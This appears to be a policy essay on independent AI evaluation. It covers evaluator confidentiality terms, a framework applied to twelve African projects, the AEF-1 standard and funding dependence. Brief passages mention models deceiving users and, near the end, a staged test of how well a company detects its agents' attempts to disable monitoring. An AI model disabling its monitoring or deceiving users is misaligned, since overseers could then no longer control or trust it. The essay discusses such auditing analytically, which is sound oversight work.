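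These measures could prevent some leaks but would weaken the evaluation. Staff may be less candid when a colleague is watching, and evaluators who can work at only one company cannot easily compare it with others. A third person told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect may be the same information people need to judge a model's risk, and METR's experience at Anthropic supports this. Figures on how much AI speeds up a company's research would help its competitors plan, but they also show how soon the company might lose control of the process.

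Evaluators' terms have improved since the summer. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its report. Apollo's November agreement lets OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, even when that information is evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

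Transluce's ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to justify. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators inside companies largely because companies use powerful models internally before anyone else can test them. If Transluce finds that an unreleased model deceives its users, the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee will get the full findings but the public will not. Delaying publication briefly would protect most commercial plans, since a company usually releases a model or replaces it within months. Redactions could also expire after a fixed period, because details of how a company trained a model in 2026 will be worth much less to a rival in 2028.

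### What confidential access can replace

Evaluators embedded in a company can answer questions that public access cannot, such as whether staff follow a written safety procedure. Without a few outsiders who have confidential access, everyone else realistically has to rely on what the company says about such questions.

These arrangements are a poor substitute for wider access in most other ways. They involve only a few people, all from organisations that the companies accepted. OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff who take part. Companies can also turn examiners down. In September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British institute for testing, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). The assessments at OpenAI concentrate on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, and nobody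 involved is assigned to check whether ChatGPT gives worse advice in Kiswahili or copies an illustrator's work.

Other researchers also cannot repeat the work. If METR misreads logs at Anthropic, a university group cannot check them and find the mistake, whereas it could recheck tests run on AuditBench's published models. When Anthropic announced its arrangement, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. The AI Evaluator Forum describes embedded evaluation as a complement to other oversight, and asks companies for greater public transparency and "broader forms of access for independent researchers".

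Secure tools could meet part of that request. A company could hold an auditing game on a closed model, in which ten outside teams remotely examine copies with and without planted faults. It could then publish each team's misses and false alarms. The weights would never leave the company, and later teams could repeat the test on the same copies. Embedded evaluators could check that the company had planted the faults as described, and then try to find some themselves, because nobody yet knows how often these evaluators miss faults.

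## Who controls the terms of access

Outsiders can have extensive access without controlling its terms. A researcher with free credits from a company, for example, chooses the question, but the company can withdraw the credits halfway through the study. The independence of the findings therefore depends partly on who designs the test and partly on who controls the models, money and computing power it needs. Adan and colleagues examine what happens when different organisations hold these two kinds of control.

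### A framework with four parts

The PAAI framework stands for power, access, adequacy and independence. A university in Nairobi might want to test whether a company's hiring model treats Kenyan applicants fairly.

Power includes both "design authority" and "infrastructure authority". The university has design authority if it decides what counts as unfair, writes the test cases and chooses how to score the answers. It has much less if it only contributes CVs to a test whose rules someone else has set. Whoever controls the computing power, data, funding and access to the model has infrastructure authority. Access means the terms on which the university can use those resources, including for how long and whether it can renew. The test is adequate if it is rigorous and suits Kenyan workplaces. The university is independent if it can choose what to test, run the test, publish the results and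 repeat the work on next year's model without anyone else's approval.

Adan and colleagues use the term "constrained independence" for a team that has design authority and all or part of the other kind, because it may still be short of money. They call it "dependent innovation" when a team designs tests but needs other people's resources to run them, and "extractive collaboration" when a team supplies data or labour to a project that others design and run.

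### Twelve African projects

Adan and colleagues searched for evaluations of AI in Africa from November 2022 to December 2025, assessed 47 candidates in detail and kept 12. Three researchers coded each project separately from public documents, then discussed their differences until they agreed. The last column shows how independent the African participants were.

| Project | Subject | Control of design | Control of resources | Independence |
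|---|---|---|---|---|
| International multilingual test | Safety of two models in ten languages | External | External | None |
| International agent test | Fraud, data leaks and cybersecurity | Shared | External | Minimal |
| Georgia Tech and Google Research | Cultural bias in medical models | External | External | Not assessed |
| University of Barcelona | AI analysis of fetal ultrasound | External | External | Not assessed |
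| Uhura | Science questions and truthfulness in six languages | African | External | Partial |
| AfroBench | Performance in 64 languages | African | External | Partial |
| IrokoBench | Performance in 17 languages | African | External | Partial |
| Qhala | Critique of an OpenAI medical benchmark | African | None used | Critique only |
| Rwandan review | Published studies of AI in universities | African | None used | Analysis only |
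| Lelapa AI | A small language model for African languages | African | Partial | Partial |
| Sunbird AI | Speech recognition in two languages | African | African | High |
| SAfriSenti | Sentiment in tweets in five languages | African | African | High |

The main result is that control of the design alone never brought more than partial independence. Adan and colleagues caution that this follows partly from their definitions, which count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. They probably understate the effect of these definitions. Their scale rates a team as "partial" if it controls design and publication but relies on resources someone else can withdraw, so a team that controlled only the design could not have scored higher.

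The scores therefore show how common it was for these twelve projects to rely on other people's resources, but not whether that reliance changed what anyone tested or published. The projects are not a representative sample. All twelve ran on time-limited resources, and none of the five that measured models' abilities had computing power secured beyond the current project.

Expensive hardware was not always the obstacle. The Barcelona study ran on a single ordinary graphics card. Hospitals in five African countries collected scans for it, but all the training and analysis took place in Spain. The South African universities behind SAfriSenti relied on their own computers, paid cloud services and volunteers, and had no outside funding.

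### Sunbird AI and Kenya's institute

Sunbird AI, in Uganda, studied how much recorded speech is needed to train a model to transcribe Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu. It designed the study, trained and tested the models, and released them openly. A Hewlett Foundation grant paid for about 20 hours on high-end processors, which would cost roughly $60 at the $3 an hour assumed earlier. Preparing the 270 hours of training audio presumably cost far more. The foundation had no say in the design, and no computing provider could stop the work, although Sunbird would need another grant to continue it.

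Sunbird also had the advantage of testing its own models, so no developer could refuse it access. Its success is weak evidence about audits of closed commercial models, because a grant cannot buy their weights.

Kenya's AI Safety Institute played very different roles in two international exercises in 2025. In February, Singapore's institute ran more than 6,000 translated prompts on two open-weight models, and Kenyan staff judged the answers in Kiswahili. For the July exercise on AI agents, Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and built the tools for them. Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and supplied the scoring guides. The published reports list Kenyan staff as co-authors but do not describe Kenya running a model.

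Kenya thus influenced what the exercise tested, but gained no documented means of rerunning its fraud tasks when a new model came out. A lack of computing power need not have prevented this. Gemma 2, one of the two models in the February exercise, has 27 billion parameters, which take up 54 GB at two bytes each and fit on a single H100 GPU. The organisers could have given each institute the test software and a modest amount of GPU time.

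### Joint testing by ten institutes

Adan and colleagues coded the role of each of the network's ten members in its three published exercises to see whether this division of work affects only poorer countries. This produced 29 records rather than 30 because the United States did not take part in the last exercise. The report on the November 2024 pilot names only the leaders, from the United States, Britain and Singapore, so the other seven members' roles in it are unknown.

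In the two later exercises, ten of the 19 recorded roles included running models. The leading institutes always ran them, and Australia ran them both times without leading. Canada, a rich country, has no record of running any. It translated, annotated and analysed, much as Kenya did. The EU's AI Office ran cybersecurity tests that others had designed. National income therefore doesn't fully explain how the roles were divided. Canada and Kenya may also have chosen their roles, but the public documents don't show whether they did.

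The people who control the scoring may also miss errors that others would catch. In the July exercise, automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the scoring model. Random guessing on a yes-or-no judgement would produce 50% disagreement. Disagreement was generally highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and Adan and colleagues observe that those best placed to detect such failures had the least control over the scoring. The February results fit this pattern less well, because Japanese had the highest rate of disagreement, 18.9%, even though Japan's institute co-led that exercise and ran its own tests.

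The network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, completed its first best-practice guidance in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). As of October, Adan and colleagues had found no further joint exercise.

### The AEF-1 standard

Evaluators have tried to set minimum terms themselves. In December 2025 Stosz and colleagues published AEF-1, a 19-page standard and checklist, for the AI Evaluator Forum. It applies to one outside evaluation at a time, and its main conditions are these:

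| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Technical access | Open-ended queries at least, and ideally access to the model's internals |
| Computing power | Enough to explore and to revise the tests |
| Time | Enough for a thorough assessment |
| Analytic autonomy | The evaluator controls the scope, the methods and the presentation of results |
| Freedom from control | The company under evaluation has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator |
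| Conflicts of interest | The evaluator discloses them, including equity stakes and staff who also work for the company or a direct competitor |
| Transparency | The evaluator explains its methods |

For example, a company would fail the access condition if it let testers send only prompts from an approved list, and it would violate the testers' autonomy if it rewrote their conclusions.

The AI Evaluator Forum points to early adoption of its AEF-1 standard by Transluce, in an evaluation of chatbots and mental health; by METR, in a report on the risks of advanced models; and by SecureBio. At least two of the three helped to produce the standard. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the forum, and METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) lists AEF-1 among the standards to which its staff contributed. Their use of the standard is welcome but is little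 evidence that other evaluators could meet it.

Adan and colleagues doubt that many evaluators could meet the AEF-1 standard. None of the eight African projects they could compare with it documented all its conditions, and they expect few academic evaluations anywhere would. A regulator that accepted evidence only from evaluators who met the standard could exclude groups that lack access through no fault of their own.

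Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard is too weak, because the checklist's question about employment covers only people who work for the company at the time of the evaluation, whereas the journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. One METR evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic during the assessment published in November, yet METR could correctly answer "no" to the question about simultaneous employment. METR disclosed the job discussion in its own report, which Bak-Coleman cites as evidence, so it told readers more than that question required.

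The rule also bars control only by the company under evaluation, so a competitor could control the evaluator without breaking it. Anthropic, for example, invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would allow Goodfire to continue its work. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

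These examples show gaps in the rules, but they don't show that any findings were biased. Most of the gaps would be easy to close, for instance by asking about the past four years and about pending job offers. An evaluator's hope of being invited back would be harder to deal with.

### Dependence on industry resources

Meredith Whittaker made a broader version of this argument in *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021). As Adan and colleagues summarise it, researchers who depend on industry's resources have reason to avoid findings that might jeopardise their future access, even if no company censors them. If so, much of the effect would be on which questions they choose, and readers could not detect it from their published papers.

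Researchers told both Longpre and colleagues and Bucknall and Trager that access had affected their choice of work. Uhura tested OpenAI's models with free credits from OpenAI, where several of its researchers worked. They had only black-box access, but a paying customer would have had the same limit.

None of this shows a researcher dropping an unwelcome finding. METR relies on AI companies for free access and tokens, yet it has criticised Anthropic's risk report. AfroBench relied on credits from Google and OpenAI, and still reported gaps in models' performance on African languages. These cases show that dependence does not always silence criticism, but not how often researchers avoid a question altogether. A better test would compare the later work of researchers who received credits with that of similar applicants whom the company turned down.

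Supporters of credits can also reply that without them there would often be no study. Adan and colleagues cite a United Nations estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have the computing power they need. Lelapa AI trained its model on eight processors that Microsoft provided free, and kept ownership of the model. The Kenyan researchers who wrote the Qhala critique needed nobody's permission to criticise OpenAI's benchmark from public documents, but they ran no models and did not test their proposed alternative.

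This is a good reason to accept credits, but it doesn't justify the terms attached to them. A company could guarantee the same credits for several years and promise not to withdraw them because of a study's findings. Combining small grants would also help. The IrokoBench team relied on five short-term sources of support and had no long-term arrangement at the end.

Two proposals would make funding independent of any single company. One, Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, calls philanthropy too unpredictable and suggests that leading companies pay into a common fund, started by their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum. A single company could then no longer cut off a critic's funding, but the companies might still do so together.

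The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. It objects that safety claims now rest entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors they select. This is a fair description of evaluators inside companies, but it overlooks researchers who pay to query models and publish what they find. A clearinghouse would make evaluators more independent of developers, as long as its accreditation rules did not favour organisations already working with those developers.

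### Advocates and journalists

Many access schemes require an affiliation that journalists and campaigners often lack. Some company programmes accept non-profits or civic groups, so an advocacy group has more options than a newspaper, and a freelance journalist has very few. A journalist can still pay to query a model, but at full price and with little protection against account suspension.

Companies and regulators have reasons to ask for an affiliation, since a university can discipline a researcher who misuses a model and has staff who know how to secure personal data. But a newspaper could give similar assurances, because it has editors and lawyers and is legally responsible for what it prints. A freelancer could apply through a university or non-profit that agreed to take responsibility for the work. Journalists would still find some conditions hard to accept, such as Cohere's demand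 to see safety papers before publication.

Excluding these groups matters because they often hear about harms from the people affected. Human Rights Watch, an advocacy group, had access to LAION's dataset and found children's photographs in it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. No one knows how many investigations have been prevented by affiliation rules, because ineligible people seldom apply.

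### From access to evidence

In September 2026, after AI companies promised to admit evaluators, the Brookings Institution, a think tank, published *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*, an article on how to make the evaluators' results useful. The title's distinction between access and evidence is important. At Anthropic, METR had deep access but could not publish most of its best evidence. The SAfriSenti team had no special access to any company's systems, but it released its collection of more than 115,000 tweets, so other researchers can check its work. METR's question was more consequential, but readers have to take more of its answer on trust.

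Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Embedded evaluators can meet the financial conditions, but they cannot be fully independent operationally while they use the company's equipment and need its permission to stay. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

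Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends using access to test specific claims. "We monitor our agents carefully" is too vague to test. Suppose a company claims to detect 95% of its agents' attempts to disable the monitoring. An evaluator could stage 200 attempts and count how many the company detects. If it detected only 170, or 85%, the evaluator would have good evidence against the claim, because a result that low would be very unlikely if the claim were true. But the evaluator would need to choose the attempts, keep them secret from the staff responsible for monitoring, and have the right to publish the count.
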